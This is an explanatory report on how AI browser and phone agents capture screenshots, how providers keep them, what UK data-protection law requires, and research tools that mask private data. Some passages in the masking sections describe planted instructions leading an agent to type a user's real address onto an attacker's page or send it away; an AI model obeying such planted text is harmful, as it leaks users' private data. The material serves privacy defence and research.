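| Screenshots from Work's cloud browser | The browser's help page gives no period | Delete the chat |
| Deleted chats and files from the macOS app | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Nothing more to do |
| Saved memories | Until the user deletes them, with deletion logs for up to 30 days | Delete the memory and the chat it came from |
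| Cookies in the cloud browser | Until the session expires or the user clears them | Clear the data for that site |

Deleting a chat may leave ChatGPT's memories from it in place, such as who the customer's supplier is and that she uses most of her power at night. OpenAI tells users to delete both the chat and the memory, and to check archived chats, files in the Library and connected apps for the same information.

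Since October 2026, users have also been able to lock a chat behind a PIN, which hides it from their ordinary history and from search. The lock protects screen images in the chat from someone who picks up the user's phone, but it doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps the chat or whether OpenAI may train on it.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that its browser extension also takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and that whatever is visible there becomes part of the conversation. Side panel sessions are saved to the user's history, and she can reopen them on her other devices. A session that began on an office computer could therefore reappear on a tablet that her children use.

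### Safety checks, staff and training

Some safeguards against misbehaving agents create another copy of the screen. Claude in Chrome can work without asking for approval at each step, which is the default in the newer version of the side panel. In this mode, an automated check examines every action before it runs. The check can include the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the check how long it keeps the copy, or whether deleting the conversation deletes it too.

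The customer can switch to approving every action herself, which should avoid this check. But she would lose a safeguard against planted instructions and have many more requests to read. For an account that holds little of value, the extra copy is probably the smaller risk.

People may also see the screenshots. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI allowed a limited number of its staff and outside service providers to view content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user who had asked for support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Users can opt out only of model improvement. OpenAI says that it logs this access and restricts it to people who need it.

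OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent was inconsistent about training. According to one passage, OpenAI used screenshots to improve models if the user had opted in; according to another, it did so unless the user had opted out. OpenAI's page on the macOS app lists training as on by default for individual accounts, at least in that app. The switch, "Improve the model for everyone", affects only new conversations, so the customer has to turn it off before she sends the agent for her bill.

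The same information can fall under different training terms depending on how it reaches ChatGPT. In July 2026, OpenAI launched a health feature in the United States and promised not to train its foundation models on the medical records that users connect to it. A month later, the company suggested using Work's cloud browser to check the cost of X-rays and blood tests in an insurance portal. Screenshots of that portal fall under the ordinary data-control settings, so a user could wrongly assume that the promise about connected records covers them.

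### Business accounts

By default, OpenAI didn't train on data from business accounts, including what ChatGPT agent saw while working. But a business account gives the employee less control over the records. OpenAI's *Data Controls* collection warns that administrators of a managed account may access, manage or retain its data. Even if a chat is locked, the employer's retention rules still apply and the chat stays in the message logs available to the organisation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* (2026).

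Suppose an office worker uses her company's ChatGPT account to fetch her own electricity bill. The account protects her data from being used for training, but her employer may keep the conversation under its own rules long after she deletes it. With ChatGPT agent, the retained logs included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions. An investigator could have read "I've downloaded your September bill, which is £94", but would not have found a record of each click.

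A contract that covers a company's other uses of an AI product may not cover its browser agent. Anthropic offers American healthcare organisations a business associate agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires before an outside company handles patient data. That agreement does not cover the Claude in Chrome browser extension, even if the organisation turns it on. Anthropic keeps the extension off by default for these customers and recommends against using it on pages with regulated data. A clinic whose staff already use Claude under the agreement could easily assume that the extension is covered too.

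Administrators can also limit capture to a list of approved sites. This is probably more useful than a retention rule because it leaves the employer with fewer confidential images to delete.

### Private data on pages without a login

A handoff at the login page doesn't keep other private information out of an agent's screenshots. A phone screenshot usually includes the top of the screen, where a message from the customer's sister can appear as the agent opens the electricity app. A cloud browser avoids this because it runs on a separate computer that doesn't receive the customer's notifications. Its screenshots will still include the sister's messages if the agent opens the customer's inbox to look for the bill.

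Open documents are another common source. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens the side panel. If a manager has a salary spreadsheet in that tab and opens the panel to ask about train times, the salaries may go to Anthropic along with the question. Anthropic therefore advises users not to open the extension while viewing sensitive information. This is sensible, but it requires users to think about the tab when their attention is on the panel.

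Apps can pass on text along with the picture. The ChatGPT desktop app for Mac has a shortcut that attaches the front window to a chat. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that this includes a screenshot and any text the window's app makes available. Depending on the app, that text could include the part of a document below the visible area. An agent that reads a web page's code can also receive more than the page shows, such as a customer's full bank account number, and the saved screenshots would not show this.

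Zhang and colleagues interviewed 15 people in China who were familiar with AI agents and found that many had no clear idea what data the agents gathered or shared. Some assumed, without evidence, that companies stored their data in the cloud or trained on it. The group was small and included only one woman, but people new to agents are unlikely to know more than these experienced users.

### What a series of screenshots reveals

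One screenshot of an electricity account reveals an address and a few digits. Screenshots from a long history of errands can reveal much more, and Cen and colleagues built PriMobiBench to measure how much. They assume the observer is the model's provider or someone else who has obtained the stored screenshots. This observer doesn't interfere with the agent or need to plant instructions.

The researchers invented 50 people and gave each of them 25 attributes, covering identity, social life, habits, health and money. An agent called Mobile-Agent-v3 carried out ordinary tasks in 16 Android apps while a program saved its screenshots. The researchers entered most of the invented people's details in the apps before the capture and used an image generator to add the other 32% to the finished screenshots. The resulting 320 recordings average 11.4 screenshots each and contain 2,960 private details,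 or about nine per recording.

Five models then read the recordings. They first listed the private information in each screenshot, then combined it into a profile of the user. The profile scores below are from the most successful prompting method, in which the model revised its profile over several rounds.

| Model | Private details recognised | Profile attributes correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 74.7% | 71.2% |
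| GLM-4.5V | 63.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.5% | 58.4% |
| Gemma3-27B | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.4% | 41.2% |

The profile score presumably counts only details planted in that recording, since no model could reliably recover the fifteen or so attributes that never appeared in it. The score also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. GPT-5-mini got 71.2% of the profile right when it worked in rounds, but only 41.7% when it described the user freely.

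GPT-5-mini correctly filled in names, genders, phone numbers and email addresses 87% to 93% of the time, and card details and income level 82% to 88% of the time. Most models got fewer than half of the habits and preferences right. To infer a habit, a model has to combine weak clues from several screens, such as the apps on the home screen and a list of past orders. The chart on the electricity account is one such clue, because it shows roughly when the household is asleep or away.

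Some of the numbers are inconsistent. Cen and colleagues report a success rate of up to 82.5% in their summary, but the best overall recognition result is 74.7%. The higher figure appears to come from a separate check of whether painted details were easier to read than the others. GLM-4.5V's overall score is lower than its scores for both details stated on screen (79.7%) and inferred details (63.9%), which is impossible if the overall score combines the two. The ranking of the models is probably reliable, but the exact percentages may not be.

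The recordings are artificial too, though GPT-5-mini did about as well on unmodified screenshots, where it recognised 81.2% of the naturally occurring private details. Cen and colleagues left out failed actions, accidental clicks and unexpected pop-ups, all of which could expose more in daily use. All five models were also far from the strongest available by September 2026, so someone determined to pry could probably learn more. The study doesn't show that any provider builds such profiles, but the customer still has a reason to delete old errands regularly, since the screenshots reveal more together than separately.

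### Recording the whole day

An agent normally captures the screen only while it works on a task, but some products record what the user does all day. OpenAI released one of these, Computer History, in its Mac app on 13 August 2026. It lets ChatGPT answer questions such as where the user left a document yesterday. OpenAI initially excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, then added them for Pro subscribers a week later.

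Computer History logs the user's interactions with apps and websites, which OpenAI calls events, and leaves out private browsing. It takes no screenshots and records no sound. An earlier preview called Chronicle did use the screen, and OpenAI's *Chronicle* page tells users to grant it permission for screen recording. An event reveals less than a screenshot because it doesn't include everything in the window. But events can cover hours when no agent was working. If the customer has included her browser and downloads the electricity bill herself, Computer History may record the visit, whereas an ordinary agent would have no record of it.

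The event files are on the user's Mac, but 9to5Mac reports that the events are processed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI says it doesn't keep the events afterward or train on them. According to MacStories, the app keeps the event files for 48 hours and uses them to write summaries, which it saves on the Mac as text files. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the summaries remain until the user deletes them. Because they are plain text, another program with access to the user's files could read them, and they may also end up in backups.

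Users have more control over this recording than over most agents' screenshots. Computer History is off by default, and in a company an administrator must allow it before employees can turn it on. Users can choose which apps and sites to include, pause recording from the menu bar, delete single entries, or erase the last ten minutes, hour or day. Erasing the last ten minutes is useful after opening something private by mistake, but only if the user remembers within ten minutes that recording was on.

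OpenAI also tells users to pause the recording during sensitive work or communications unless the people involved have agreed. This leaves the user to decide when to pause or ask. Someone who writes to her cannot tell whether Computer History is running, and she is unlikely to interrupt a conversation with a friend to ask permission.

### What data-protection law requires

In the UK, most of the binding rules come from the UK GDPR, whose main principles match those of the EU GDPR. It doesn't cover purely personal or household use of data, so a customer who sends an agent to fetch her own bill generally has no duties under it. A property manager who collects tenants' bills does have duties, as does an AI company that decides for its own purposes to keep the pictures or train on them. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection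 regulator, stresses that an organisation can't pass its responsibility to an agent, because an agent is not a legal entity.

An organisation must have a clear purpose for the personal data it uses, and the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for that purpose. A screenshot of the whole account overview is hard to justify under this rule when the agent needs only the link to the bill. A developer could reply that the agent has to look at the page to find the link. The question would then be whether the developer could have covered the address and bank digits first, or avoided the page by using a connected app.

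Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance which information an agent may use for each purpose, while others argued that agents work better with more context. The ICO accepts that agents need data, but it says organisations should not give them access to information just because it might be useful later. A company would therefore find it hard to justify keeping every screenshot in case a future model could learn from it.

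The tenants and the customer's sister have less control than any user, because they have no account with the AI company and no settings to change. An organisation that obtains personal data from someone else normally has to tell the person concerned within a reasonable period. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't know that an organisation is using their information. The law makes an exception if telling them would take disproportionate effort, and an AI company would probably rely on that exception for names in the background of a screenshot. People also have a right to ask for their data to be erased, but they can hardly use that right if they don't know the screenshot exists.

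Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion and several other subjects. An organisation needs an additional legal ground to use such data, such as explicit consent. An agent looking for an invoice in a company inbox could capture an employee's message about her chemotherapy without anyone having asked for her consent. The ICO adds that an agent may infer such information even when its task is unrelated to health, and that organisations should check for this possibility in advance.

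If an agent is likely to create a high risk for people, the law also requires the organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how it will reduce them. The ICO mentions other measures, such as masking personal information or having the agent ask before it opens certain data. These are ways to meet the law's requirements, and an organisation may choose different ones.

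The ICO published its views on agents in January 2026 in a report that is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes. The ICO planned public consultations in 2026 on its guidance about automated decisions, and Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it is also developing a statutory code on AI, which would carry more legal weight. The duties already apply, though, so before sending an agent into twenty tenants' accounts, the property manager should write down why he needs the bills, assess the risks, and tell the tenants that an AI company will receive pictures of their accounts.

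## Masking sensitive content while the agent keeps working

Data-protection law favours sending only what a task needs, but an agent's screenshot normally contains the whole page. Masking software on the user's side covers or replaces the sensitive parts of each observation before the model receives it, and the agent keeps working without a pause. On the customer's account overview, the software could cover her address and bank digits and leave the link to the September bill visible.

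### From the real screen to the altered copy

The software first has to find the sensitive items, for example by using field types, key prefixes or a small local model. It then checks whether the task requires each item. To download the bill, the agent needs the link and the month next to it, but not the customer's name, her address or the consumption chart.

A black box is enough for an item the agent doesn't need. But suppose the supplier requires a customer number to show older bills, and the customer included hers in her request. The agent has to enter the number, so the software replaces it with a typed placeholder such as `NUM#1`, a label that gives the type of item but not its value. A list on her computer links `NUM#1` to the real number. As with Browser Use's password placeholders, the model outputs an instruction to type `NUM#1`, and the software enters the real digits. The software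 then has to replace those digits again in the next screenshot.

An item that appears in several forms is harder to track. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) gives the example of a delivery task with a full New York address. A later screen shows "5th Ave." in one place and "Apt. 24B" in another, and then a form asks for the city. A list of exact strings can't connect these fragments to the full address. Yuan and Li's software splits the address into parts and gives all the fragments the same placeholder. The model can then request one part, such as `ADDR#2.CITY`, which the software replaces with "New York".

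One test of this method used tasks that an agent could complete only by using a hidden value. The agent succeeded in 17 of 30 runs with one planning model and 20 of 30 with another. With exact matching, where the software reused a placeholder only for identical text, it succeeded in 8 and 7. Much of the gain came from the 18 runs that needed only part of an address, where exact matching never worked. In the other 12, the agent succeeded in 11 and 8 runs with the method, and in 8 and 7 with exact matching.

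Placeholders reveal a little about the items they hide, such as their type, where they appear again and sometimes their length. To measure this, Yuan and Li asked other AI models to recover the hidden values. Of the items that stayed hidden when the software erased them, adding placeholders let one Qwen model recover 0.7%, compared with 8.6% for an earlier placeholder system called AbI.

Text that the software failed to hide was a much bigger problem. Over five-step sessions that the researchers generated themselves, the same reader recovered all or part of 21% of the English items and 12% of the Chinese ones. AbI did worse, at 35% and 70%. On a separate set of captured screenshots, the reader recovered about 8% of the private fields.

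Restoring the real values is also risky. Yuan and Li leave it to the agent's program to determine where a value may go. If planted text misled the agent into typing `ADDR#1` on an attacker's page, the software would fill in the customer's real address, even though the model had never received it. So a developer should limit each placeholder to certain sites, as Browser Use does for passwords.

### Finding the button and checking the number

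Masking works best when the model only has to navigate a page. If the customer's account number is printed above "Download bill", the software can cover the number and the model can still recognise the button. But the model may click less reliably, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in tests by Wang and colleagues when black boxes covered the private items.

Masking gets in the way when the task is about the hidden value. Suppose the customer has moved house and wants the agent to check that the bill shows her new account number. If the number is blacked out in the image the model receives, the model can't tell. Placeholders help somewhat, because if the number in her request and the number on the bill both become `NUM#1`, the model can conclude that they match.

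That conclusion depends on the local software reading the page correctly. If it mistakes an 8 for a 3 in one of two identical numbers, they get different placeholders and the agent reports a mismatch that doesn't exist. If it tolerates small reading errors, as AbI does, it could treat two account numbers that differ by one digit as the same. It would be safer for the software to compare the numbers using the page's text and return only "match" or "no match" to the model. This works for a question the developer anticipated, but it doesn't help a model judge whether a meter reading of 48,210 looks like a typing error for 4,821.

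PrivacyGuard can also mix up addresses. If a property manager looks after a Flat 3 in two buildings, a screen that shows only "Flat 3" could refer to either. PrivacyGuard picks the matching address that it used most recently. In 6,000 generated trials of such choices, it picked the wrong one 714 times, or about 12%. The agent could then enter the wrong tenant's address, and the model would be unlikely to detect the error because it receives only the placeholder.

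### Pausing for some items and hiding the rest

People interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said they wanted control over their data but didn't want to supervise every step. In response, the researchers built PrivWeb, an add-on for web agents, in September 2025. PrivWeb hides every item it recognises as private unless the user lets the agent have it, and sorts these items into three levels.

| Sensitivity | Kinds of information | What PrivWeb does |
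|---|---|---|
| High | Financial information, ID numbers, online identity, email addresses | Pauses the agent until the user selects "Allow" or "Deny" |
| Medium | Names, addresses, phone numbers, demographic details, health | Hides the item and lists it in a side panel while the agent continues |
| Low | Location, affiliation, time, education records | The same, further down the panel |

On the electricity account, the agent would stop at the amount due, which would presumably count as financial information. PrivWeb would hide the address and let the agent continue. Some of these classifications are debatable. For instance, PrivWeb interrupts the user for an email address but not for a colleague's message about chemotherapy.

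PrivWeb's local model, Qwen3-8b, looks for sensitive items in the text of the page's code. PrivWeb then deletes what the model flags, either from the code or from a fresh copy of the page that it uses for the screenshot. In a test on 107 recorded sessions, the model averaged 75.4% accuracy and took 6.4 seconds per page, or about 77 seconds for a dozen pages. PrivWeb also can't read text inside an embedded PDF, which is how many suppliers display a bill.

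Zhang and colleagues then had 14 people try three versions of the add-on, doing two tasks with each. One was the full PrivWeb, one showed what was private but gave the user no control over it, and one did neither. Participants found notices without controls more frustrating than the full version. One said, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all." Participants rated the full version above both others for protecting personal information, and 13 of the 14 preferred it.

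Ratings of perceived control, general user experience and willingness to use the tool did not differ reliably between the versions. This is surprising for a tool built to give people control, but a study of 14 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The study also found no reliable increase in mental effort, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that the pauses required no extra effort. The ratings also measure how protected people felt, not how much sensitive information the agent received. Users could click on an item PrivWeb had missed to hide it, but they hardly ever did, so most missed items would probably have stayed visible.

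### Hiding what the task doesn't need

PrivWeb treats an address the same way whether the agent is downloading a bill or updating the address. CAPED, the phone privacy layer that Shen and colleagues described in June 2026, starts from the request, which a small local language model converts into one or more sets of three facts: the app, the subject and the type of subject. For example, "Send a message to Bob in WhatsApp" becomes WhatsApp, Bob, person.

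By default, CAPED shows everything on public screens, hides only pictures in galleries, maps, files and financial pages, and hides both text and pictures in messages, contacts and health apps. It can then unlock items in the app named in the user's request. It unlocks text that mentions the subject of the request or is close to it in meaning, but unlocks a picture only if a local vision model confirms that it shows what the user asked for. CAPED replaces names in the remaining text with placeholders such as `PERSON_1`, which match those in the request.

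These rules wouldn't protect the electricity account very well. Even if CAPED recognised the supplier's app as financial, it would leave most text visible by default, probably including the bank digits. "Get last month's bill" doesn't name a particular item, so CAPED would probably classify it as "open", the broadest permission, as it does requests such as checking the latest order. In successful runs, tasks with this broad scope had a leakage score of 0.614, compared with 0.191 for the others. A score of 1 means a reader of the screenshots could infer every planted detail that the task didn't require. Health and financial details count for more in the score.

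In their 28-task privacy test, Shen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

| What the software did | Tasks fully completed | Leakage in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 0.766 |
| Replaced sensitive text only | 24 | 0.752 |
| Applied the screen's defaults but ignored the request | 9 | 0.028 |
| Used the request but didn't verify individual items | 21 | 0.124 |
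| Full CAPED | 25 | 0.268 |

The version that did not use the request leaked the least, but it hid so much that the agent failed to finish 19 of the 28 tasks. The full version leaked more but allowed the agent to keep working.

Its average also combines very different results. In three mock apps the researchers made, leakage fell from 1.000 to 0.217. In Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, it fell only from 0.433 to 0.347, and the agent completed seven of nine tasks instead of eight. Nine tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the effect, but the customer would be using real apps.

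On the 116 ordinary tasks, where the researchers didn't measure privacy, the agent completed 13 fewer with CAPED. It failed 19 that it had completed without CAPED and completed six that it had failed without it. Hidden buttons rarely caused the new failures. More often, the altered screenshots led the agent to take a different route or use up steps it couldn't spare, so allowing more steps might recover some of the loss. Some of the failures came from the test environment.

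CAPED added 5.7 seconds at the start of a task and 2.3 seconds to each step, or about 34 seconds for a task of a dozen steps. It ran on a computer, with a separate service for the heavier models, so these times don't show how fast it would be on a phone. CAPED's design also lets the agent request a hidden item and the user approve the request, but in the tests the program approved requests automatically. Nobody knows yet how often users would have to answer these requests, or how carefully they would do it.

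### Learning what a particular user would hide

CAPED applies the same rules to everyone. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that also takes into account who the user is and who will receive the information. A property manager may be happy to let an agent read a tenant's consumption while it prepares that tenant's statement, but not while it writes to a contractor.

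Before a raw screenshot leaves the user's device or the employer's own server, MaskClaw reads the text and fields on it and searches a local store of rules. Each rule specifies the app, the user's role, the recipient, the intended action and the evidence that triggers the rule, and leads to one of three responses: Allow, Mask or Ask. Specific rules override general ones, and Ask takes priority over Mask. If no rule fits well enough, MaskClaw falls back on cautious checks, such as whether the task needs the item and whether the user trusts the recipient. A conventional program makes the final decision. A local vision model checks whether the screen contains what the rule requires, but can't change that decision.

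Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 832 screens, rebuilt from common app layouts for three invented users. The last column gives the share of screens needing the user's consent on which the method asked for it.

| Method | Correct responses | Asked when it should |
|---|---|---|
| MaskClaw with its rules | 71.7% | 37.7% |
| Search for known text patterns | 55.7% | 0% |
| MaskClaw's local model without the rules | 53.3% | 11.3% |
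| Cloud model with the user's profile | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Cloud model with fuller context | 16.6% | 97.1% |

Because "Mask" was the right answer for 438 of the 832 screens, a program that always chose it would have scored 52.6%. The pattern search and the local model without rules did only slightly better. The cloud model with fuller context chose to ask on 754 screens, which would interrupt people too often to be usable. But the cloud models had no rules, so their low scores don't show that local models judge privacy better. Comparing the two versions of MaskClaw is more useful, and suggests that the rules help a good deal. Even with them, MaskClaw failed to ask in more than 60% of the cases where it should have.

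Choosing "Mask" also doesn't guarantee that the software covers the right part of the screen. A separate automatic audit of 558 screens with visible private data flagged 149 of the processed screenshots, nearly all because sensitive text might still be readable.

MaskClaw can also learn from corrections. If the property manager keeps cancelling when the agent is about to send tenants' names to a meter-reading company, MaskClaw drafts a written procedure for handling this. It tries variations of the procedure, scores them on fixed tests, and keeps one only if it also passes a check on when the agent asks the user and the order in which it acts. Across five scenarios, including a large bank transfer and a photo clean-up, the share of correct decisions rose from 24% with the initial procedures to 100% with the learned ones.

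However, each scenario had only 8 to 15 tests, and the researchers designed the corrections themselves. In the bank-transfer and photo scenarios, about seven in eight drafts failed the final check. A sample of the learned procedures, tried on the main set of screens, fixed five cases and spoiled seven. A preference right for one recipient or app can evidently cause mistakes elsewhere, so users should be able to read and delete what the software has learned.

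Zhao and colleagues did all of this offline. No agent had to finish a task using the masked screenshots and no real user answered a question, so the results don't show whether MaskClaw would interrupt people too often or slow down their devices.

### Keeping the model on the device

Most of these designs are what Wang and colleagues call hybrids, in which a local component protects the data and a more powerful remote model does the planning. The local component usually has to be small, and small models make more mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues tested detection, GPT-4o reached 82.1% accuracy, Qwen3-8b 75.4%, and a model half its size 58.9%. But using GPT-4o in PrivWeb would mean sending the unmasked page to OpenAI.

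Local protection can be fairly quick if it avoids a language model. Yuan and Li use a small model to read text from the image and written rules to find private items. On a phone from 2022, preparing a screenshot took 1.4 seconds on average, most of it spent reading the text, and the software used about a gigabyte of memory. The agent completed 14 of 16 tasks, but the test used only one phone and a few tasks.

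A user can also run the whole agent locally, as Microsoft intended for Fara-7B. The screenshots then don't have to go to a model provider, although the agent may be less capable than the largest remote ones. A local agent can still misuse what it reads. It could paste the customer's bank digits into the wrong form, save them in a log that the developer collects, or follow planted instructions and send her address to an attacker. Masking helps here too, because an agent can't give away an address it never received, but it isn't a defence against a misled agent. Shen and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the threats they consider, and Yuan and Li exclude misuse of the agent's actions.

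The list that links placeholders to real values also needs protection, since it gathers the customer's private details in one place. PrivacyGuard normally keeps the list only in memory, and in the experiments deleted it after an hour without activity. An optional testing mode writes the list to a file, so developers should turn that mode off before giving the software to customers.

### When to mask, ask or hand over

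Masking suits items that the task doesn't need, such as the customer's name and address on the account overview, as long as an occasional miss would do little harm. If the agent has to copy an item without understanding it, as with her customer number, a placeholder is better than a black box. Over many tasks, small misses can still add up to the kind of profile that PriMobiBench measured, so masking doesn't remove the need to delete old screenshots.

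Asking the user is better when the model has to read the item and the user is entitled to share it. To compare two bills for the customer, the program could ask once, "Share your August and September totals?", and keep everything else masked. If masking leaves the agent stuck, the program should also ask, because revealing the hidden item automatically would undo the protection without the customer's knowledge. The program should keep data about the property manager's tenants masked or keep the agent out of the account.

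The agent should hand control to a person for passwords, one-time codes and new API keys, or use a password manager that fills in the login without showing it to the model. Masking that misses one item in 50 would be excellent for addresses, but one readable screenshot of a password can be enough to let someone into the account. A person should also take over when a mistake would be serious and checking for it requires digits that the software hides. For example, before a supplier starts taking payments from a new bank account, the customer can compare the account number with her bank card in a few seconds.
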